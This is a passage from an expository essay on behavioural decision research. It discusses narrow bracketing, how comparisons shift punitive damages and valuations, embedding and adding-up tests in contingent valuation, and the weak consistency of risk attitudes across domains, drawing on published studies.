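The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that is just as good as the gamble. Here it is −1/r times the logarithm of the expectation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the certainty equivalent of both gambles together is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. Such a person therefore cannot fall into Rabin and Weizsäcker's trap.

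### Joint, separate and conditional judgments of risk

If gambles are related, deciding on each one separately can lose money even for a person with constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose a coin toss decides a person's income from two sources. Her job pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and her investment does the opposite, so she is certain to receive $100. If she considers each source by itself, she may value it at only $40 and exchange it for a sure $45. After both exchanges, she has $90 instead of $100. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, note that narrow bracketers neglect opportunities to hedge, that is, to hold one risk because it offsets another.

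Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, model a person with income from several sources who sorts the sources into brackets, finds the certainty equivalent of the total income within each bracket, and adds these up. They prove that such a person always respects dominance only if her choices are those of someone with a single bracket. A risk-neutral person meets this condition because bracketing doesn't affect her choices. Having two or three large brackets instead of many small ones limits the problem without eliminating it, because she makes no dominated choices among sources that vary if they are all in the same bracket. When the sources are independent, using several brackets doesn't lead to dominated choices if she has the same constant absolute risk aversion in all of them.

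The model adds certainty equivalents, not utilities. This matters to anyone combining scales, because adding utilities can create a preference for spreading money across sources even when no risk is involved. Suppose the utility of income from each source is its square root. One dollar from each of two sources then gives a total utility of √1 + √1 = 2, while two dollars from one source gives √2 + √0 ≈ 1.41, even though the person has two dollars in both cases.

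Bracketing income is a special case of Ke and Zhang's broader theory, in which a person can judge the risks to two attributes in three ways. They illustrate these with a policymaker who is thinking about two generations, each of which will be either rich or poor:

- Under the first policy, one coin toss makes both generations rich or both poor.
- Under the second, one toss makes exactly one of them rich.
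- Under the third, each generation has its own toss.

If she judges the risks *jointly*, she scores each pair of outcomes and averages the scores. The third policy is then an even mixture of the first two, so she can't strictly prefer it to both. If she judges them *separately*, she looks only at each generation's chance of being rich, which is one half under every policy, so she is indifferent between the three. But she may well think the third policy is best, because under it a child's prospects do not depend on whether the parents were rich. This preference makes sense if she judges the risk to the second generation *conditionally* on what happened to the first, since knowing whether the parents were rich settles whether the children will be under the first two policies but not under the third.

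The theory can combine the three ways of judging attributes by arranging the attributes in a tree. A person judges attributes at the same point in the tree jointly, those on different branches separately, and those further down conditionally on those above. Different trees can sometimes describe the same choices, but Ke and Zhang prove that there is always a unique simplest tree.

This complicates the test for additive independence, in which an interviewer changes how the levels of two attributes are paired and sees whether the resident minds. In ordinary expected utility theory, a resident who never minds must have an additive utility function. Ke and Zhang do not assume that expected utility theory holds across attributes. In their model, she might judge the two risks separately and then combine the results in another way, such as by multiplying them. Even genuine indifference to the pairing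 would therefore not justify adding her scores.

### Is it too hard to think about everything at once?

Suppose a city has to say yes or no to 30 projects. If each project's value is independent of the others, 30 judgments are enough. If any project can affect the value of any other, there are 2³⁰ (over a billion) packages to compare. Nobody could consider all the decisions in a lifetime together, so perhaps narrow bracketing is just what sensible people do when they have limited time to think.

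The economist Modibo Camara has proved a theorem that makes this idea precise. It assumes that a person's risky choices over outcomes with many dimensions satisfy the axioms of expected utility exactly. It also assumes that the choices are *tractable*, meaning that some algorithm could make them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Under these assumptions, she chooses as though she were bracketing. If her preferences treat all the dimensions alike, her utility must be a sum with one term for each dimension. Otherwise, some dimensions may interact, but the interactions must be sparse enough for her to work through the decisions a few at a time.

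The theorem has limits as an account of what people do. It relies on a version of P ≠ NP, the hypothesis that solutions to some problems are fundamentally harder to find than to check. It concerns how difficulty grows with the number of dimensions, so it can't explain why anyone would fail to compare the four packages in the 1981 experiment. It describes the choices a person makes and doesn't imply that she consciously splits up her decisions. The additivity it derives is across dimensions, so narrow bracketing can still be harmful when two choices both supply money.

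The result also depends heavily on the assumption about expected utility. Camara shows that a person with strongly interacting values may be better off using a quick rule of thumb, which usually finds a good package but sometimes makes inconsistent choices, than insisting on choices that are both consistent and tractable. So limited time to think implies only that someone who is both perfectly consistent and quick must act as though their values were nearly separable. It does not imply that people's values are in fact separable.

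### Mistake or shortcut?

Rabin and Weizsäcker regard choices like A and D as errors. They consider the defence that people care about gains and losses as news, and so might reasonably feel each gamble's result separately. But in their experiments the results arrived at the same time, so there was no separate news. The strongest evidence for their view is that people overwhelmingly rejected the worse package when they could see it. Someone who really preferred to treat gambles separately would presumably have kept choosing it.

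On the other hand, Ellis and Freeman's early version suggests that narrow bracketing may be a heuristic that people either follow or don't, because so few people fell between the two extremes. If people were weighing how much attention to give the other choice, we would expect more partial adjustment.

These views are compatible. Saving effort is a good reason to be in the habit of deciding one choice at a time, but it hardly justifies doing so for two gambles on the same page. Narrow bracketing in the experiments is therefore best described as a mistake that comes from a generally useful shortcut. It is much less clear how much people lose by using this shortcut in ordinary life. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not try to measure how often people meet pairs of choices like theirs, and the closer a person's preferences are to linear, the less she loses by ignoring her other choices.

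Bracketing complicates value elicitation even before any answers are combined, because the same answer means different things depending on how the person brackets. A resident who turns down a small but favourable gamble is slightly cautious if she considered it alone, but extraordinarily cautious if she considered it as part of her lifetime wealth. A clearer example comes from the experiment on sharing money, in which practically everyone wanted equality. In one part, participants divided $16 between two strangers. The narrow bracketers split it almost evenly, at $8.25 and $7.75. The broad bracketers all chose $14 and $2, because in the other part they gave nothing to the first stranger and $12 to the second, so that both received $14 in total. The average split was $9.20 and $6.80, which wrongly suggests only a moderate concern for equality.

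Narrow bracketing can also make people pass independence tests that they should fail. In the usual test, a resident says what a hectare is worth with 60 people injured on the roads, and then with 48. If she answers $50,000 both times, her values may be independent, or she may have ignored the number of injuries. Fallucchi and Kaufmann's results make the second explanation a serious possibility. When workers were asked about "15 extra" sequences, they wanted about the same pay whether or not they had 15 others to do, so an analyst would have concluded that the other 15 made no difference to them. The group that saw the totals wanted significantly more.

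If narrow bracketing is a mistake, the remedy is to include the background in the options. The interviewer would offer "48 injuries and 340 hectares" against "48 injuries, 300 hectares and a lower tax bill", instead of saying "assume that 48 people are injured" and then asking about wetland. This makes the other domain harder to ignore, though 29% of people still chose the worse package in one of Rabin and Weizsäcker's combined questions. It may also change what the resident thinks a hectare is worth. Whether her broader answer should then replace the narrow one is a separate dispute.

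If deciding one choice at a time is a reasonable way to save effort, making residents consider everything at once helps less, since they would probably fall back on some other shortcut. The analyst can keep most questions narrow and combine the answers by computer. But if a resident considers wetland and injuries separately, the answers contain no information about how the two interact. The analyst still has to choose a few pairs of domains where an interaction seems likely and large enough to change a decision, and ask about those together.

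## What happens to a trade-off when another domain comes into view?

People often value something differently when they have to compare it with something from another domain, even if they have learned nothing new about it. Sometimes this reflects a real interaction between the two goods, but in many experiments only the question changed.

### Damages for injury and fraud

American courts can order a company to pay punitive damages, a sum meant to punish it, on top of compensation for the victim. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001, published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues asked 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas, to judge such cases. Each participant read a summary of about 200 words. The defendant was always a company with annual profits of around $150 million that already owed $500,000 in compensation. Most participants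 said how much it should pay in punitive damages, while a third of them rated how severe the punishment should be.

Each participant then read a second case, said whether this company deserved more, less or the same punishment as the first, and judged it on the same scale. The researchers paired each physical injury with a financial harm. In one pair, one company's childproof safety cap failed and a child needed a hospital stay, while another company sold repainted cars as new. The other injuries involved a careless surgeon and a defective steering system, and the other financial harms involved a broken supply contract and a trustee who favoured one client.

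Participants who judged an injury case by itself gave a median award of $1 million, averaged over the three cases. When they had to compare the injury with a financial harm, the figure was $2.25 million. The median awards for financial harm did not change significantly. The severity ratings shifted in the same way as the dollar awards.

The same people also judged pairs of public causes, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers and protecting dolphin breeding grounds. Support for the human health causes rose when people compared them with environmental ones, while support for the environmental causes stayed about the same or fell slightly.

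Financial awards can fall steeply as well. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an experiment in which some of the 114 participants judged one case and others judged two. The company owed $500,000 in compensation for a child's injury in one case and $10 million for a business fraud in the other.

| Median punitive award | Judged alone | Judged together |
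|---|---|---|
| Child's injury | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Business fraud | $5 million | $0.5 million |

Three quarters of the people who saw both cases gave the larger award for the injury. This reversal is more dramatic than the one in Travis County, but it probably has two causes. The $10 million in compensation may have anchored people who saw the fraud case alone and raised their awards. The larger study avoids this problem because compensation was the same in every case.

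### Judging a case against others of its kind

Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, although any cabin is bigger than any eagle, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Sunstein and colleagues argue that people judge wrongdoing in the same *category-bound* way. A juror who hears only about the child compares the injury with other injuries, and a juror who hears only about the cars compares the fraud with other frauds. If both are fairly bad examples of their kind, they may arouse similar outrage. Most people think that harming someone's body is worse than harming their finances, but this belief doesn't affect their judgment until a comparison brings it to mind.

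Adjectives whose meaning depends on the category cause no confusion, because everyone understands that a large bird is smaller than a small building. Dollars, however, are supposed to be absolute, like metres. Sunstein and colleagues therefore conclude that the comparison changed people's outrage itself, not just the words they used for it.

Another problem the researchers describe casts doubt on that conclusion. People have no settled idea of how many dollars correspond to a given degree of outrage, so two equally outraged juries may award very different sums. Suppose a participant has just awarded $2 million for fraud, more or less arbitrarily, and thinks the injury is worse. She has to award more than $2 million for the injury to express this, even if it outrages her no more than it would have if she had read about it alone.

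An earlier experiment by Kahneman and Ritov avoids this difficulty by looking at how people rank problems. It used seven pairs, each with one environmental and one public health problem. One group stated what they would pay towards solving each of 12 to 14 problems, treating each independently. Among those who offered different amounts for the two problems in a pair, only 41% offered more for the health problem. Another group chose which of the two projects to keep if there was not enough money for both, and 66% of their answers favoured health. Arbitrary use of the dollar scale can't easily explain this difference, because someone who uses large or small numbers throughout still ranks the problems. In five other pairs, both problems came from the same category, and the two methods gave similar results, as the category explanation predicts.

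Governments may make category-bound judgments too. Sunstein and colleagues found that the penalties set by American regulators usually made sense within a single area, such as workplace safety, where worse violations carried heavier fines. They made little sense when compared across agencies. Each agency had considered its own kind of misconduct, and nobody was responsible for checking that the penalties were consistent with one another.

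A city with separate departments could make the same mistake. Suppose the wetland survey had given $65,000 per hectare instead of $50,000. The wetland scheme would then be worth $2.6 million, more than the road scheme at $2.4 million. But if comparing the two raised residents' figure for a serious injury by 9%, from $200,000 to $218,000, the road scheme would be worth more, at about $2.62 million.

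### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Comparisons can also reverse preferences between two things of the same kind. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. Some students saw one of two candidates, and others saw both.

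| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| KY programs written in the last two years | 70 | 10 |
| Grade average, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Average salary offered, candidate seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |
| Average salary offered, both seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to differences in *evaluability*, which is how easily people can judge an attribute without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. The number of programs therefore had little influence on the salary they offered a single candidate. When they saw both candidates, it was obvious that one had written seven times as many programs as the other.

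If this explanation is right, giving people the missing information should remove the reversal. Another experiment tested this with two CD players. One had less distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and so better sound, but held only 5 discs instead of 20. Few people know whether 0.01% distortion is good or bad, so half the experiment included the range for most players on the market, 0.002% to 0.012%.

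| Average price offered | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |

Without the range, the preferred player depended on whether people saw one player or both. With the range, they preferred the one with better sound either way.

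This helps anyone who must ask about one domain at a time, because a single sentence of background may provide much of the benefit of a comparison. For example, a transport department could tell residents how many serious injuries occur in the safest and most dangerous cities of similar size. Such information is more limited when the options come from different domains. Telling a juror the range of harm in fraud cases would help her place one fraud among others, but it would not tell her how frauds rank against injuries.

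Quantities are often hard to judge alone, which is a serious problem for *contingent valuation*, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for something that has no market price. In a 1992 survey by Desvousges and others, different groups said what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people pictured a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and reacted to that image, so the number hardly mattered. People attend more to quantities when they see several of them, but they still tend to treat the number as one more consideration instead of multiplying by it.

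### From $85 to 29 cents

If people respond so weakly to quantity, the values of the parts can add up to far more than the value of the whole. Ten projects that each save 2,000 birds would together be worth $800 by these answers, while one project that saves 20,000 would be worth $78.

*Embedding* is the general name for results like this, where the value people place on a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of a larger package. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes the 1992 experiment by Kahneman and Knetsch that made the term popular. Some people said how much they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others how much they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which was only one part of it. The two averages were about the same. But people offered much less for the rescue equipment and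 personnel when they had just valued the whole package.

Kemp and Maxwell (1993), in *Exploring a Budget Context for Contingent Valuation Estimates*, produced the most extreme example. People who considered only protection from oil spills off the coast of Alaska were willing to pay an average of $85. Another group said what they would pay for a broad package of public programmes and then divided this sum among the items in it. According to *Part-Whole Bias* (2008), a blog post on the subject, they kept subdividing until they reached Alaskan oil spills, which received $0.29. (Kahneman and colleagues describe the package more narrowly, as environmental protection.)

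Repeated division can produce a number as small as $0.29 by itself, so that figure may not be the more considered one, even though these people had thought about everything else that needed money. Suppose someone offers $100 for all public programmes and, at each of four stages, splits the money equally among four headings. The last item receives $100 ÷ 4⁴, or 39 cents, regardless of her views on oil spills. People who weigh up a hierarchy of objectives do sometimes lean towards equal shares.

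Kemp, Leamer and colleagues (2017) give another reason for caution in *Some findings from further exploration of the "composite good" approach*, a survey of about 2,400 California households on oil spills off the state's central coast. Again, people assigned much less to oil spills when they divided up a larger sum. Some participants then voted on the oil-spill programme by itself, and their support was only slightly lower than that of people who had not done the budget exercise. If dividing the money had convinced them that the programme was worth almost nothing, their support should have fallen much further. A sizeable proportion of participants also had trouble understanding how the parts related to the whole.

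Perhaps people treat these questions as requests for donations. Someone who gives $20 to a wildlife charity doesn't expect to solve the whole problem and needn't give ten times as much if the problem is ten times as big. Baron reports an experiment designed to rule this out. Baron and Greene told participants that the size of the project was fixed, and that it would go ahead only if more than half of them were willing to pay their share of the cost. These instructions didn't make participants more sensitive to the size of the project.

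Another possible explanation is that people are paying for the "warm glow" of taking part, which doesn't depend on how much good the project does. But ratings of a problem's importance, which involve no contribution, are also insensitive to quantity, as are the amounts people would pay for safety devices in their own cars. Jones-Lee and colleagues found that people would pay only about 20% more for a device that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000.

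Embedding also occurs outside hypothetical questions. *Part-Whole Bias* cites a 1997 experiment by Bateman and colleagues that found it when people traded restaurant vouchers.

### When should the parts add up?

Some embedding is rational. Suppose a birdwatcher would pay $60 for the city to restore either of two nearby wetlands but only $80 for both, because one gives her most of what she wants. Asked about each wetland separately, she offers a total of $120. This is more than the pair is worth to her, but her answers are consistent. Economists call the two wetlands substitutes. Limited income can have the same effect, since money spent on one project isn't available for the next.

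The sums must agree, however, if she values the parts in sequence. Once the city has restored one wetland and she has paid her $60, the other should be worth exactly $20 to her. To see why, let Y be her income, a the most she would pay for wetland A, and b the most she would then pay for wetland B. Each payment leaves her exactly as well off as before, so, writing v for her level of wellbeing,

v(neither, Y) = v(A, Y − a) = v(A and B, Y − a − b)

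The two ends of this chain show that a + b is the most she would pay for both wetlands together. If the city restores B first, the individual payments may differ, but their total must be the same. This is the *adding-up test*. It assumes only that her preferences are stable and that she prefers more money to less. The two goods don't have to be separable, because b already includes any interaction between them.

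Goods can also be worth more together than apart. If a pond attracts birds only when there is a reed bed next to it, the separate values will add up to less than the value of the pair, but the sequential values must still add up to it.

In *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, Randall and Hoehn (1993) show that embedding occurs with ordinary purchases. Using a statistical model of household spending in the Dominican Republic, they calculated the value of an 80% cut in the price of rice. It was worth 23.3 pesos when it came first, but only 14.8 pesos when it came after price cuts for nine other groups of food, a fall of 36%. For a 95% cut, the fall was 55%. If the price of rice doubled instead, the compensation a household would need increased from 14.0 pesos when this was the first price to rise to 16.2 pesos when it was the tenth.

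Kahneman and colleagues don't think income can explain results like the fall from $85 to $0.29, a drop of more than 99%, because the sums are too small to make much difference to a household's budget. They find substitution equally implausible. In one survey, Toronto residents offered almost as much to clean the lakes of a single region as to clean every polluted lake in Ontario. If substitution were the reason, cleaning that one region's lakes would have to satisfy most of the public's demand for clean lakes.

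Randall and Hoehn reply that the relevant budget is much smaller than a household's wealth. Housing, schooling and other long-term commitments take up most of the household's money, and someone answering a survey may consider only what she normally spends on environmental causes. A few programmes could use up that sum. This might explain a large drop in value, but it is hard to believe that it explains a drop of more than 99%.

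The clearest evidence against substitution comes from a survey that Baron describes, in which Diamond, Hausman and Leonard asked people what they would pay to prevent logging in wilderness areas. People would pay little or no more to protect three areas than to protect one. If this was because one protected area was enough for them, a second group, told to assume that one area was already safe, should have offered little for another. That group offered just as much, as did a third group told to assume that two were already safe. In the notation above, a and b were both high, but the stated value of the whole was far below their sum. Unless paying for the first area would have severely strained people's budgets, no stable preferences can produce these answers, however strongly the goods interact.

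### The dispute over river and lake quality

In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) ran a test of this kind on a set of water quality improvements. They divided the programme into four successive parts and asked different groups about each part and about the whole. Each person said yes or no to a single price between $10 and $405. The estimated value was about $201 for the whole programme and about $610 for the four parts combined. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either the survey had failed to elicit truthful answers or people's true preferences do not fit standard theory.

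The economist John Whitehead disputes this in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"* (2017), where he argues that the survey did not meet the conditions for an adding-up test. A question about the second part should tell people that the first part is in place and that they have already paid for it. By his account, the survey left this out, so people in effect valued the four parts independently, and their answers could legitimately add up to more than the whole. Desvousges and colleagues had used a simulation to check for the effect of limited income, but Whitehead says they did not address substitution.

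He also found problems in the data. For the whole programme, 61% of people said yes at $45 but 69% said yes at $80, and support hardly fell over wide ranges of prices. Only 172 people answered this version, and they came from an online panel that people had volunteered to join. When so many people still say yes at the highest price, the average depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the amounts beyond it. Whitehead reproduced the original estimate and tried three others:

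| Method | Sum of parts minus whole | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, which gives a lower limit for the average | $409 | Yes |
| Average, allowing some people to place a negative value on cleaner water | $168 | No |
| Average, with positive values only | $680 | Yes |
| Median | $187 | No |

Whitehead counts the two statistically insignificant differences as passes. This is generous, because the parts came to more than the whole by every method, and a real difference can easily be insignificant in a small, noisy sample. The median is also a poor choice, since the medians of four parts need not add up to the median of the whole, even if each person's values add up.

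A 2020 reply by Desvousges and colleagues listed twelve mistakes in Whitehead's analysis. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, accepts one of them. The published version of his comment checked only whether the margins of error for the whole and the parts overlapped, but margins can overlap even when the difference between two estimates is statistically significant. He then calculated a new 95% range for the value of the whole programme, using only positive values, and got $234 to $2,062. The sum of the parts, $1,114, falls inside this range, so he maintains that the data do not show a failure to add up. But almost any result would have passed with a range this wide, so the data don't show that the values add up either.

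Better data might give a clearer answer. Desvousges and colleagues based their questionnaire on an earlier survey by Chapman and others, who interviewed a large random sample in person and valued the whole programme at between about $237 and $320. *Estimating the Benefits to Florida Households from Avoiding Another Gulf Oil Spill* compares a randomly recruited online sample with a volunteer one, and only the random sample passed the test of paying more for a larger benefit. Some apparent incoherence may therefore come from inattentive respondents. Careful surveys can also find a weak response to the size of the benefit. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people in Norway about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. In their main analysis, the only significant difference was between a very large spill, at 1,869 kroner,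 and a small one, at 1,086 kroner, though they trace part of the weak response to confounding factors.

The dispute also has financial stakes, because American courts accept contingent valuation for calculating what polluters owe. Exxon sponsored the 1993 volume that contains Kemp and Maxwell's study. According to Whitehead, BP funded the work by Desvousges and colleagues after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Whitehead himself consulted for the State of Florida on the damage from the same spill. These interests are a good reason to look closely at choices such as which average to report, though they don't make any of the results wrong.

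Whitehead concedes that even a well-designed adding-up test might be too hard for the people taking it, who would have to imagine having a benefit and having paid for it. He notes that researchers have also had difficulty getting values to add up for ordinary market goods in laboratory experiments.

### Interaction or unstable measurement?

A change in someone's valuation can be evidence that two goods interact only if something relevant has changed between the questions, such as how much money or how much of another good she has. The rice calculations meet this condition because the other foods had become cheaper. The punitive awards don't meet it, because another company's sale of repainted cars did not make the child's injury any worse. The change from $1 million to $2.25 million therefore reflects unstable measurement. The programmer experiment also shows instability, but a milder kind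 that better information might remove.

Embedding is a mixture of the two. A good can rightly lose value when it comes late in a sequence, but the total should stay the same, and in the wilderness survey it changed. The river and lake results are ambiguous because it isn't clear whether people valued the parts in sequence.

If the value of a hectare of wetland really depends on the number of road injuries, an analyst building an overall objective can add a term for that interaction. But if residents give a lower figure for wetland only because the questionnaire has just mentioned injured cyclists, the term would wrongly predict that wetland becomes more valuable as the roads get safer.

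The city could separate the two effects by asking four groups of residents. Everyone would read how many people the roads injure, with half the groups reading 60 and half reading 48. Within each half, one group would answer only the wetland questions, and the other would first answer questions about injured cyclists. Suppose the average values per hectare were as follows:

| Injuries stated | Wetland questions only | After questions about cyclists |
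|---|---|---|
| 60 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 48 | $70,000 | $50,000 |

In both columns, a hectare is worth $20,000 more when the roads are safer, so the interaction is real and the formula should include it. The questions about cyclists lower the value by $20,000 in both rows. No formula for the residents' preferences can explain that drop, because the two groups in each row were valuing the same wetland in the same city. The analyst would know how much the value of a hectare rises when injuries fall from 60 to 48, but not whether it rises from $50,000 or from $30,000.

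Real answers would probably be messier. Residents who bracket narrowly might ignore the number of injuries unless the questions about cyclists drew their attention to it, so the interaction would appear only in the right-hand column. The city would need that column to discover the interaction, even if it doubted whether to use the lower values there.

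## Do attitudes to risk and delay carry over from one domain to another?

Measuring how cautious someone is takes many questions, so analysts would like to measure it once and use the result everywhere. Economists who model insurance or saving often borrow a figure for *risk aversion*, how strongly people dislike risk, from studies of quite different decisions. They also borrow *discount rates*, which measure how much less people value a benefit because it comes later.

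Utility independence doesn't justify applying a risk attitude measured in one domain to another. Even if a resident's attitude to gambles over wetland never depends on how safe the roads are, they may still be willing to take risks with wetland but cautious about injuries.

### The same order or the same number?

Suppose an analyst scores three employees for risk aversion, once from their health insurance choices and once from their retirement savings choices. Higher scores mean more caution.

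| | Health insurance | Retirement savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 9 |

The *ranking* is perfectly stable, since Chloe is the most cautious in both domains and Ana the least, but the *level* changes. An analyst who used Chloe's 3 from health insurance to predict her savings would expect her to invest as Ana does. Tripling everyone's health insurance score would solve the problem, but the analyst could learn the factor of three only from some savings decisions. A stable ranking therefore shows who is likely to be cautious in a new domain, but reusing the number itself requires a stable level.

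### Six decisions at one company

In 2004 the aluminium producer Alcoa introduced a new set of benefits for many of its American workers, who had to make their choices again. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) uses six of these choices, made by 12,752 employees. Five concerned insurance for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability. The sixth was how much of their retirement contributions to put into nearly risk-free funds. The options within each choice differed almost entirely in financial risk, so the researchers could rank them from riskiest to safest and test whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one choice also did so in the others.

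| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Retirement investment and any of the five insurances | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The correlations fell only slightly when the researchers accounted for predicted and actual claims, so they probably don't arise mainly because people who expect to be ill buy more of every type of insurance.

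These correlations would fall short of 1 even if each employee had the same attitude to risk in every domain. If dental cover is so cheap that only the boldest employee declines it, and health cover so expensive that only the most cautious employee buys it, the two choices will be almost uncorrelated. Einav and colleagues therefore used two fairer benchmarks. An employee's other insurance choices explained at least four times as much of the variation in a given insurance choice as age, sex, pay and other demographic facts did. The same employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the options changed, had a correlation of only 0.20. By these standards the insurance choices have a good deal in common with each other but not with the retirement choice, which demographic facts predicted about ten times as well as the insurance choices did.

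To study levels, the researchers worked out which values of risk aversion could explain each choice. If someone's health plan fits any value above 2 and her investments fit values from 1 to 3, a single value between 2 and 3 explains both. The model also included a correction factor for each domain, the same for all employees, to account for influences such as a general tendency to underestimate dental bills. With the best-fitting factors, one value per person could explain all six choices for about 30% of employees. That includes the 5% who took the safest option every time, whose choices the model can always fit with suitable factors.

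Without the factors, the share drops to 5.3% in the article's text, or 8% in its table. Most of this drop comes from the retirement choice, since adding a factor for that domain alone brings the share up to 28%. Among the five insurance choices, a common value fits the choices of 31% of employees without any factors and 38% with them. But 26% of employees bought the most cover each time, so these percentages are weaker evidence of a common level than they seem.

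In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether households have the same level of risk aversion in two domains that seem closely related, home and car insurance. They compared the deductibles households chose, which are the part of each claim a household pays itself. They rejected the hypothesis that the level was the same, and many households appeared more cautious about their homes than about their cars. However, they assumed that households know their true chances of making a claim. A family that overestimates the risk of a burst pipe would look more cautious about its home even if it had the same attitude to both risks.

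The ranking of people by how cautious they are can also change between contexts. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices across five kinds of property and liability insurance. The ranking of households was stable between contexts with similar stakes but not between contexts with very different stakes, and differences in wealth or access to credit did not seem to explain this. A survey about small sums may therefore poorly predict even who will be cautious about large ones.

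### Bungee jumping and bank accounts

Psychologists have looked at a wider range of risks. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked people how likely they would be to try bungee jumping, cheat on an exam, co-sign a friend's car loan or drive home after three drinks. They first gave 101 such items to 560 students at Ohio State University, then developed a shorter scale covering financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The students were not consistently cautious or bold across these domains.

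*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) presented a revised version of the scale for adults and found that risk taking varied about seven times as much within a person, across the five domains, as it did between people. This ratio could be high even if everyone kept the same rank in every domain, because differences between domains that people share count as variation within each person. For example, most people would sooner disagree with an authority figure than have an affair with someone's spouse.

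The most thorough evidence on rankings comes from Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. The measures were questionnaires about willingness to take risks, self-reports of how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things, and behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries for real money.

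| | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Between one questionnaire measure and another | 0.20 |
| Between one behavioural measure and another | 0.08 |
| Between a questionnaire measure and a behavioural one | 0.06 |

The researchers also found a general factor, a single underlying score that accounted for part of the variation in many measures. Scores on this factor were stable, with a correlation of 0.85 when 109 participants repeated all the measures six months later. But the statistical model explained only 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Most of the rest of the explained variation was specific to areas such as health, finance and recreation. The general factor explained almost none of the variation in the behavioural tasks.

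The tasks correlate weakly with one another partly because they are noisy. Scores on the same task six months apart correlated at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.68 for the questionnaires. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures, also reports that behavioural measures are much less stable over time. But noise can't be the whole explanation. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.46 that measured the same thing should correlate at about 0.46, far above the 0.08 that Frey and colleagues found. An AI developer or a city that measured caution with one lottery game would learn little about how the same people behave in another lottery game, let alone how they feel about road safety.

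Whether a general score or a domain-specific one predicts better seems to depend on the outcome. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues found that a general attitude, estimated from questions about several domains, predicted choices in a financial task better than people's financial attitudes did. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* reports a less favourable result for general preference in predicting how often people actually take risks.

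### Different choices from the same attitude

Someone who goes skydiving but keeps all her money in the bank may have only one attitude to risk. Weber and colleagues separate the attitude from the perception with a simple equation:

preference = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The number b is the person's attitude to perceived risk. Suppose a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. She rates a skydiving course at 5 for benefit and 3 for risk, so her preference for it is 5 − 3 = 2, and she signs up. She rates a business venture at 5 for benefit and 6 for risk, so her preference is 5 − 6 = −1, and she declines. She dislikes perceived risk equally in both cases, and her choices differ because she sees more risk in the venture.

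In their data, differences between domains were associated more with differences in perceived risks and benefits than with differences in b. They describe a similar finding about entrepreneurs, who differ from other managers in being more optimistic about the risks, not in liking risk more. In *Domain Effects and Financial Risk Attitudes*, Vlaev, Kusev and colleagues (2010) presented identical gambles as decisions about pensions, salaries, mortgages, insurance and other financial matters, and found that the setting changed how risky people thought the gambles were.

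The distinction matters in practice because publishing accident statistics could change the risk residents perceive without changing b. But perceived risk and attitude are harder to separate than the equation implies. Someone who longs to skydive may call it safe for that reason, so her rating of the risk partly reflects her attitude.

People's other assets and risks can also make their choices differ between domains. An employee with large savings elsewhere can take more risk in her retirement account, and bearing one risk may make a person more or less willing to accept another, even an unrelated one. Einav and colleagues could not see employees' outside investments, so they matched about a third of the employees to public records of their home values. Among people with similar housing wealth, the correlation between health insurance and retirement investment choices was still below 0.07.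 This makes hidden wealth a less likely explanation for the weak correlation, although housing is only part of a person's wealth.

A third possibility is that people value successive amounts of a good differently. If a second $1,000 means less to someone than the first, she may turn down a fair gamble for that reason, even if she doesn't dislike risk itself. The decision theorists James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed in 1982 that attitudes to risk might be stable once this effect was removed. Weber and colleagues report that two later tests found no gain in stability.

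### Waiting for money and waiting for health

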